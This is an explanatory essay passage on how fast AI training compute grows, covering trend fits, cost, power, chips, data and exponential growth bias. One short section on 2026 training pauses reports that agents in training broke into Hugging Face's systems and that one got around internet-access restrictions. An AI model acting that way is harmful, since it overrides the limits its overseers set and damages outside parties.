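David Orban, a technology entrepreneur, made an argument close to Kurzweil's in a post called "Jolting AI". (In mechanics, jolt is the rate at which acceleration changes.) He discussed OpenAI's 2019 chart, in which training compute doubles every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. He acknowledged that two straight segments would describe the data, but thought it "much more useful" to think of increasing acceleration, and asked whether the doubling time would fall to a few weeks or even a few hours. He correctly treats increasing acceleration as a shrinking doubling time, but his evidence is a single change. A second fall by the same factor of seven would bring the doubling time to about two weeks, whereas later estimates are longer than 3.4 months.

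Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, use the phrase "double exponential" in at least three ways in "The AI Dilemma", a talk they gave shortly before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Raskin first uses it to make a claim about feedback, saying that progress so far is exponential and that AI systems which generate their own training data will bring about a double exponential. Harris then describes AI as an arms race that strengthens every other arms race, "an exponential on top of an exponential". If he means two exponentials multiplied together, the product is still an ordinary exponential. Later, Raskin says he missed important developments if he didn't check Twitter a couple of times a day, and he calls this living in the double exponential, where the phrase just means "very fast".

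They offer no data on training compute. Some of their examples involve AI improving AI, such as a model that made a quarter of the code it was given run 2.5 times faster. But a double exponential requires each round of improvement to make the next one come sooner, and a one-time gain doesn't do that. Even if this speedup applied to every training run, it would equal about seven months of growth at 4.5x a year, and growth would then continue at the old rate.

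### One break in the trend

The strongest evidence for acceleration is the break in the trend that Orban noticed. OpenAI and Sevilla et al. both found that training compute doubled roughly every two years for decades and then, starting sometime around 2010 to 2012, every few months. On a logarithmic chart that starts in the 1950s, the line bends upward, so growth over the whole period has been faster than exponential.

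A single change of slope is enough to produce this bend. OpenAI observed that researchers rarely used graphics processing units (GPUs) for machine learning before 2012, and suggested that the new trend came from changes in what was possible and how much people were willing to spend. A field moves from ordinary processors to GPUs only once. Jurvetson, who had republished Kurzweil's chart, warned elsewhere that people can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments of a trend begin and end (quoted in Nagy et al.).

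Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute doubled every 21.3 months on average from 1952 to 2010, and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. For a smooth double exponential to match both averages, its doubling time would have to halve roughly every 15 years.

| Year | Doubling time on the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 1952 | nearly 9 years |
| 2010 | 7.5 months |
| 2022 | 4.3 months |
| Mid-2025 | 3.7 months |

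If growth were double exponential, the doubling time would keep getting shorter. This is hard to check for the early years because the dataset has so few early systems. It is easier to check for later years, when the doubling time among frontier models got longer. Epoch AI's growth rates for these models convert to a doubling every 4.3 months between 2010 and mid-2020 and every 5.8 months since 2018.

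### Epoch AI's comparison of curves

In 2024, Epoch AI tested the shape of the trend using AI models released from 2010 to May 2024. It compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose growth rate changes once, one that can also jump to a new level at that point, and a hyperbolic curve. It scored them by the Bayesian information criterion.

| Models | Simple exponential | One change of slope | Change of slope with a jump | Hyperbolic | Resamples in which hyperbolic beat simple |
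|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (top 10) | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 276.1 | 0% |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 261.6 | 0% |
| Notable | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 1354.5 | 24% |
| Notable language models | 682.7 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 693.3 | 0% |
| Top 10 language models | 151.2 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 169.9 | 0% |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, since each row uses different data. As a rule of thumb, statisticians treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence.

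The last column comes from bootstrapping, a way to see whether a result depends on a few data points. Epoch AI created 1,000 new samples by drawing models at random from the original one, putting each model back after drawing it, so that some appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. It then fitted all the curves again to each sample. If a curve wins in nearly every sample, its advantage doesn't come from one or two unusual models.

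For frontier models, the hyperbolic curve scores 37 points worse than the simple exponential and never beats it in a resample. This gap is much too large to come from the penalty for an extra parameter. The curve fits poorly because it bends upward while the data do not. It also predicts the models that Epoch AI left out of the fit less accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.02 against 0.74 for the exponential.

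Both curves with a break do far better than the simple exponential on the frontier data. Epoch AI calls the curve with a single change of slope a "discrete acceleration", although the slope can also fall. It therefore reports in its appendix that the frontier data favour a discrete acceleration, even though growth in the fitted curve slows to 3.3x a year.

The result is less clear for notable models, which include many small ones. The simple exponential has the best score, but the hyperbolic curve is only 2.7 points behind and scores best in 24% of the resamples. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. The resampling percentages are weak evidence, and the 24% is not the probability that growth is hyperbolic. The curve with a jump scores best in 46% of the resamples despite scoring 9.5 points worse on the real data, probably because duplicated models create small clusters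 that a more flexible curve can follow.

Epoch AI did not test a double exponential, so its comparison can't strictly reject one. A double exponential can be very close to an ordinary exponential. If Kurzweil's fitted curve for hardware applied to training compute, a doubling time of 6.0 months in 2012 would fall only to 5.1 months by 2026. The errors in the estimates are too large for anyone to detect a change that small.

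The frontier result still counts against the double exponential. If the data bend downward, a straight line fits them better than any curve that bends upward, so the best-fitting double exponential is almost straight. It would score slightly worse than the simple exponential because it has an extra parameter. Anyone defending the claim has to argue that there is an upward bend too slight to see, and such a bend would not bring the doubling time down to weeks in the near future.

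The test also starts in 2010, just after the old trend ended. Epoch AI noted that growth might appear to accelerate smoothly in a longer record, and left that question for later work.

### The slowdown around 2018

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had already seen hints of slower growth among large-scale models. A few months before Epoch AI published its comparison, Andrew Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) also reported that growth had slowed. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took Epoch AI's data and kept only the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line that bends toward slower growth fitted these models far better than a straight one. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in his analysis to around 2017. The finding is more convincing because Lohn and Epoch AI defined the largest models differently, but both used the same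 compute estimates, with the same errors.

Lohn also pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which grew from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This is weaker evidence, because compute can grow just as fast with longer gaps if the jumps in size become large enough.

Epoch AI's figure of 4.2x a year since 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them would lower it to 3.3x. The break in the trend could have come at any time between October 2016 and August 2019. Allowing the trend to jump at the break raises the recent rate to 4.8x without the AlphaGo systems, or 4.4x with them. The slowdown is fairly well supported, but its size depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

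The explanations for the slowdown are even less certain. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that a "compute overhang", or spare hardware that developers could quickly put to use, ran out at about 10^22 FLOP. Lohn attributes the slowdown to diminishing returns. He calculated that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the success rate on a set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%, and that even a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. Both explanations could be true, but the overhang fits the timing better because growth slowed several years before anyone was spending $100 million on a training run.

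More recent data show how easily short periods mislead. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) calculates the median training compute of notable models in each year. It rose 48-fold between 2023 and 2024, from 6.3 × 10^22 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to a doubling every two months. In 2025 it rose only 1.35-fold, a doubling every 28 months. Someone looking at only one of these years might conclude that growth was exploding or that scaling was over. Most of the swing probably reflects which models were in the sample each year, since many large language models entered it in 2024 and the developers of some of the largest models no longer publish details about them.

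### Whether AI research could supply the feedback

Even if training compute has not grown double exponentially so far, it might do so in future. AI systems already write code and help with research, so they could speed up the work that produces their successors, as computers do in Kurzweil's equations.

The equations themselves show that feedback alone is not enough. Their first half contains a complete feedback loop, in which knowledge improves computers and computers produce knowledge, and it leads to a plain exponential. The outcome then depends on whether progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Leaving out the constants, a more general version of the model is

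dW/dt = N × W^a,

where a measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to create more. Kurzweil's double exponential is the case in which a is exactly 1. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date, as he recognised.

He did not work through the case in which a is less than 1, where each advance makes the next one somewhat harder. Suppose a is 0.5 and the resources, N, double every two years. W eventually grows in proportion to N², so it quadruples every two years. If a is 0.9, W eventually grows in proportion to N^10 and doubles every 2.4 months. In both cases the doubling time settles at a constant value, so the growth is only exponential. Exponentially growing resources therefore produce a double exponential only if there are no diminishing returns. The history of hardware suggests that there are diminishing returns, because resources grew much more than the doubling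 time fell.

Training compute counts only the arithmetic that chips perform. If AI systems discover better algorithms, developers get more from each FLOP, so effective compute rises while training compute stays the same. To speed up the growth of training compute, AI would have to help design better chips, build data centres faster or earn the money to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the doubling time should instead get longer, because larger runs take longer to prepare. Developers once only had to rent a small amount of compute. By the 2020s they had to negotiate for tens of thousands of GPUs, and larger runs need new data centres and more chip factories.

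In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Feedback is still possible, since AI may make researchers faster without replacing them. A research institute's work also differs from designing chips or training models.

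A feedback strong enough to matter for training compute should eventually make hardware capacity double faster and faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that sales of new AI chips, measured by computing power, have grown more slowly than in 2023. Neither figure is a sign of acceleration, although the data-centre record covers only about three doublings, too few to show a gradual change.

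## What produces the growth and what could slow it

A developer can increase a model's training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer, or keeping them busier. Training compute is the product of these four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × running time × utilisation.

As Pilz, Sanders and colleagues report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips with a combined top speed of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, Colossus would need

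5.0 × 10^26 FLOP / (2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 86,400 s a day) ≈ 72 days

for a training run as large as Grok 4's. With half the chips it would need 145 days.

### How much each factor contributes

Epoch AI fitted separate exponential trends to the number of chips used to train frontier models since 2018, the speed of those chips and the running time. Because these quantities multiply together, their yearly growth factors multiply too. The base-2 logarithms of those factors, which count doublings per year, add up.

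| Quantity | Growth a year | Doublings a year | Share of growth | Growth scaled to match the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.76 | 40% | 1.78x |
| Running time | 1.53x | 0.61 | 33% | 1.60x |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.50 | 27% | 1.46x |
| Product | 3.65x | 1.87 | 100% | 4.17x |

The three trends multiply to 3.65x a year, but training compute grew 4.17x. The product is lower because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the three quantities only for models where it knew all of them, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is not significantly different from 4.17x. The last column therefore divides the 4.17x among the factors in proportion to their shares.

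Utilisation probably contributed little. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, and utilisation rose about 1.1x a year among them, which would account for 7% of the growth. Utilisation is usually 30% to 50%, so even raising it to 100% would only double or triple training compute.

The shares depend somewhat on which models are in the sample. When the sample is the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for a larger share of the growth, 48%.

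### What the growth has cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of training 45 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They started with the price of the chips, servers and networking equipment, but counted only the value this hardware lost during each training run, because it can be reused. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. They then added the cost of electricity.

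By this measure, the cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. A check using cloud rental prices for the same chips made the runs about twice as expensive on average but gave a similar growth rate, 2.6x a year. Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, and could be off by a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs.

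A headline about the "cost of training" could mean the cost of using the hardware for the training run or the cost of buying it. For GPT-4, the first was about $40 million and the second was about $800 million.

Training costs grew 2.4x a year, or 1.26 doublings, while training compute doubled 2.06 times a year. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing for the rest. This split is rough because the cost data start earlier than Epoch AI's decomposition, and spending's share could be anywhere from about 50% to 80% given the interval for cost growth. It agrees with Epoch AI's view that most of the growth came from spending.

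The final training run is part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues examined four models in more detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and estimated that experiments, failed attempts and other development work brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, counting company shares as part of their pay, and energy for 2% to 6%.

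### The machines behind the largest runs

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating.

| Measure | Growth a year | 90% interval | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at 16-bit precision | 2.5x | 2.4x–2.7x | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x–1.8x | 200,000 |
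| Power requirement | 2.0x | 1.6x–2.2x | 300 MW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.8x–2.1x | $7 billion |

Performance grew faster than cost or power because the chips improved. Performance grew 2.5x a year and cost grew 1.9x, so the performance a dollar bought grew about 1.3x a year. Energy efficiency improved at nearly the same rate, 1.34x a year. Neither improvement came close to matching the growth in size, so each new generation of supercomputers has cost much more and needed much more electricity.

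The performance of the leading company-owned machines grew 3.0x a year at the fastest precision available, and training runs became 1.4x longer each year. Together these account for training compute growing more than 4x a year (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2). The 2.5x figure for performance growth is lower because it includes government and university machines, which grew more slowly, and leaves out the gains from moving to lower precision.

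The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies are less open about their machines than governments are. But its figures agree with the data on training compute, which is reassuring because those data describe models rather than machines. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known training runs, so developers had some room to train larger models without building new supercomputers.

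### Effective compute

Developers also get more out of each operation as network designs, training methods and data improve. Effective compute includes these gains. If a developer performs five times as many operations as before, and its algorithms need only a third as many to get the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. The training compute of frontier language models also grows 5x a year, so by this estimate their effective compute grows 10x to 30x a year. The range is wide because researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly and have to infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same test scores.

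*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much higher estimate. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. At 60x a year, the compute required halves every two months, compared with every 7.6 months at 3x. The author prefers a median estimate because a few unusual models, such as xAI's Grok 3, have little effect on it. The data leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, but the author expects this to make the result too low, if anything.

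Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier. A later developer can copy methods that others have tested, or train a small model on text generated by a larger one. The small model looks very efficient because its training compute doesn't include the larger model's. So a rate of 60x a year would not mean that the leading developers' own algorithms improve that quickly.

### How long a training run can last

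Longer training runs have produced about a third of the growth, but running time is the factor that developers are least able to keep increasing. Running time has grown about 1.4x a year for the largest language models released since 2020. Runs that last for years make little sense when chips and algorithms improve quickly, because a developer that starts later can use better ones.

This trade-off has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of r a year. If the run lasts L years, the developer has to start with technology that is L years old by the end. Its effective compute is then proportional to

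L × e^(−r × L),

which is highest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x, so

r = ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.40, and L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Uncertainty in the inputs gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft. In this model, a full year of training gives only 6% less effective compute than the best length, but two years gives less than half as much. The model also assumes that developers keep the technology they start with, when in practice they can add new chips or change some of their methods during a run. Even so, the model gives good reason to expect running times won't keep growing 1.4x a year for long.

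If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute for frontier language models would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, and would double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster, but that would require more money and electricity.

### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined four possible limits on training: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays in the computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030 and, according to The Decoder, identified power and chip production as the biggest obstacles. Such a run would use about 10,000 times more compute than GPT-4, or 400 times more than Grok 4. To reach that size from Grok 4 by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3x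 a year, which is slower than the historical rate.

Power becomes a limit because a supercomputer needs all its power at once, and usually in one place. If the trends found by Pilz and colleagues continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected power to constrain further growth more than chips or money. In *Scaling Intelligence*, written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI estimated that all AI data centres in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 GW at the time.

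The total power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power used by AI worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by the state of New York. Energy is still a small part of the cost of a model, so paying for electricity is less of a problem than building power plants and grid connections, which can take years.

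A developer can get around the power limit at any one site by spreading a training run across several data centres, but these must then exchange large amounts of data over long distances during training. A run at a single site is limited by the size of the largest data centre, and growth in that size may be about to pause. According to posts by Epoch AI collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, no data centre is likely to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI expected capacity to return to its earlier trend soon afterwards.

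### Chips and memory

A developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's only if the developer takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI's capacity has grown about 4x a year, while the world's has grown 3.3x a year according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's capacity probably grew even faster than OpenAI's in 2025.

Epoch AI illustrates the consequence with a simple scenario. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so after five years it is

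20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%.

After that, they could hardly grow faster than chip production. That point is several years away, but it would come sooner if three or four other developers grew at the same pace.

Sales of new chip capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which may also be too slow to keep the world total tripling. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant, and the cause could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, the total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and partly because the chips were more powerful. Even so, supply was tight in 2026, and hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year.

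AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which stores the model's numbers close to the processor and delivers them quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A shortage would limit the number of usable chips even if the processor factories had spare capacity. Memory that is too slow would lower utilisation, because the processors would spend more time waiting for data.

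### Data and delays

Training a larger model normally requires more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if the model and dataset grow by the same factor, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as many tokens. Scaling at the same rate from Grok 4's training compute to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 20 times as many tokens. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong essay, argues that natural text will run out around 2029.

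A developer that runs out of text can still use more training compute by repeating the same text or training on text written by other models. But the extra compute may improve the model less, which would make its cost harder to justify. Developers can also train models on problems instead of text, but they need many suitable problems and reliable ways to check the answers.

The last limit in the 2024 analysis is what Epoch AI calls the "latency wall". A model learns in a long series of steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it. Within a step, data must pass through the network's layers in order, and chips must exchange their results. More chips let a developer process more examples in each step, but they can't remove these delays, and beyond a certain point the extra examples teach the model very little. If a run can't last much more than a year, the delays limit how many steps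 it can contain.

### Willingness to spend

Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to reach nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, while chips became about 30% more cost-effective. Together, these rates allow purchases of new computing capacity to grow by

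1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2x a year.

Once the leading developers are using most of the world's supply of AI computing power, total spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double each year for their training compute to keep growing 4x a year. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

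The companies paying for the build-out are already spending nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. In June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They can borrow or raise money from investors, but then they have to convince more people that the investment will pay off.

Revenue has helped to convince them so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company growing this fast can justify a much larger training run, although revenue can't triple every quarter for long.

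Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in stages, perhaps increasing the scale tenfold and checking the returns before going further. A thousandfold increase all at once would be disastrous if the returns didn't come. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

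A developer may choose not to increase training compute even when it could, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. Each previous generation of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

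Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. A language model learns to predict text in pre-training, and developers then adapt it to their purposes in post-training. Post-training increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

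New methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about ten times less pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training now needs $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. These are round numbers based on limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks. Still, a reduction of this size explains how a smaller training run could produce a better model.

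OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an existing Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users. These explanations are plausible but inferred, because OpenAI has not published the compute figures or its reasons.

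Epoch AI expected the decrease to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI's table of estimates ends too early to test the prediction.

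### Computing that the trend leaves out

GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller, but OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI projections based on media reports. Much of this pays for experiments, which the standard measure of training compute excludes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024, more than final training runs and inference.

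Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what counts as training compute. The model learns from huge numbers of its own attempted answers, and outsiders seldom know how many. An estimate that covers only pre-training would miss the compute used to generate them. When a larger model writes training material for a smaller one, it's also debatable how much of the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

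Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and AI agents use more to carry out long tasks in many steps. None of this is training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity overall. OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

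A developer has to divide its chips among these uses. If longer reasoning improves answers more cheaply than a larger training run does, growth in training compute can slow while total AI computing continues to expand. Training compute can also grow faster than the total if developers move chips back to training. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. A 90-day training run using all of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the total used to train Grok 4.

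### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI interrupted some of its training for reasons unrelated to the supply of chips or money. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access.

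Short pauses have little effect on a trend this steep. If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% below where it would otherwise have been, and a one-year delay leaves it 80% below. Longer pauses, or regulation that limited the size of training runs, could slow growth even if physical resources were plentiful.

### How long the growth can continue

Epoch AI makes the most detailed case for continued growth. *AI in 2030*, a successor to its 2024 analysis, argues that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. It says the most credible reasons these trends might change are shifts in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research and development, which could speed up growth.

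Growth this fast has little precedent. According to the 2024 analysis, 4x a year is faster than mobile phone adoption in the 1980s, which peaked at 2x a year, and the spread of human genome sequencing between 2008 and 2015, at 3.3x. Growth could still continue, but the lack of precedent is a reason for forecasters to be cautious about assuming that suppliers will keep up.

Epoch AI's researchers have also made many of the arguments that growth will slow. In September 2025, they argued that longer preparation times would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. In May 2026, Josh You wrote that compute growth at the leading developers was not sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". *Slowdown After 2028* goes further, arguing that funding can't support the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating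 this decade's increase in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 analysis was about what was technically feasible, while the later arguments are mostly about who would pay for it. They also cover different periods. Even according to the September 2025 article, training compute could grow 5x a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. Reaching the 2024 target for 2030 requires only 3x a year from Grok 4 onwards.

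The more pessimistic argument is stronger for later years. Training compute has outpaced chip production partly because training runs have become longer and used a growing share of the world's chips. Neither can increase indefinitely. Without further increases, training compute would eventually have to grow at about the same rate as the world's computing capacity. At 2.5x to 3x a year, it would double every eight or nine months instead of every five or six.

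## Why people underestimate exponential growth

Even if training compute grew only 2.5x a year, it would increase nearly 100-fold in five years. Most people who estimate such a figure in their heads arrive at a much smaller one. Psychologists have studied this tendency to underestimate exponential growth since the 1970s. Economists, who became interested because it affects saving and borrowing, call it exponential growth bias. The main experiments used invented indices, savings accounts and virus cases rather than AI models, but the arithmetic is the same.

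### Continuing a series of numbers

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the bias, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in 1975. They showed people the value of an index in successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is 22,026. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct value.

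The answers followed a pattern, which Timmers and Wagenaar describe in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). If the true growth factor is g a year, people continue the series as if the factor were

k × g^β.

Someone who extrapolates correctly has k = 1 and β = 1. For most people who saw numbers, β was about 0.20, so they used only about a fifth of the exponent. The other parameter, k, reflects how willing a person is to give large numbers, whatever the growth rate. If training compute grows 4x a year, a person with β = 0.20 and k = 1 expects it to grow by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 1.32, a year. Over five years, this person expects 4-fold growth, when the correct answer is 1,024-fold.

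In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers had people judge duckweed spreading over a pond, which is easier to picture than an index. People still underestimated the growth, so abstract numbers are not the only cause of the error.

A low answer in these experiments isn't always a mathematical mistake. Five numbers are consistent with many curves, and most things that grow exponentially eventually slow down. Wagenaar and Timmers tried to rule this out by telling participants to assume that nothing would hold the process back, but some may have found that hard to imagine. The same ambiguity affects forecasts of training compute. A forecaster who expects 100-fold growth over five years may have made a compounding error, or may have correctly allowed for compounding but expected a chip shortage to slow growth.

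### Growth at a known rate

People underestimate exponential growth even when they don't have to work out the pattern themselves. Savers usually know the interest rate, yet *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, a 2011 article on retirement saving, reports that most participants in one experiment expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman compared people's errors in estimating interest rates with their finances. They used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total for a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. A person who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The correct annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only at the beginning. Households that made larger errors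 had more short-term debt relative to their income, but not more long-term debt. They also saved less, held a smaller share of their assets in stocks and had lower net worth.

This is only indirect evidence about exponential growth. The difference between 20% and 35% comes from the shrinking debt rather than from compounding, and the survey didn't pay people for accurate answers. People who are bad at interest calculations may also differ from others in ways that affect their finances. But a later study by Stango and Zinman makes it more plausible that the errors themselves do harm. Borrowers who made larger errors paid higher interest rates on personal loans, and the gap narrowed after lenders had to disclose the annual rate.

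Levy and Tasoff (2012) measured the bias more directly in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They asked a representative sample of Americans questions about growing assets and paid them according to their accuracy. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends. About a third ignored compounding completely, and 96% underestimated it to some extent. Full accuracy was associated with 62% more life savings than complete neglect of compounding, after adjusting for income, education, age and other characteristics.

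### A model of partial compounding

Levy and Tasoff model the bias by assuming that people compound only part of the growth. A quantity starts at P and grows at a rate i per period for t periods. The person lets a fraction α of the growth compound and treats the rest as simple interest, which adds the same amount each period:

perceived value = P × [(1 + α × i)^t + (1 − α) × i × t].

If α is 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct. If α is 0, nothing compounds and growth seems linear. The median α in the American sample was 0.53.

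Training compute that grows 4x a year adds three times its own value each year, so i = 3. After five years, the correct multiple is 4^5 = 1,024. Someone who takes the first year's gain and adds it again every year gets 1 + 3 × 5 = 16. With the median α, the perceived multiple is

(1 + 0.53 × 3)^5 + 0.47 × 3 × 5 = 2.59^5 + 7.05 ≈ 124.

| Years | No compounding (α = 0) | Partial compounding (α = 0.53) | Correct (α = 1) | Partial estimate as a share of the correct value |
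|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 9.5 | 16 | 60% |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 64 | 34% |
| 4 | 13 | 51 | 256 | 20% |
| 5 | 16 | 124 | 1,024 | 12% |

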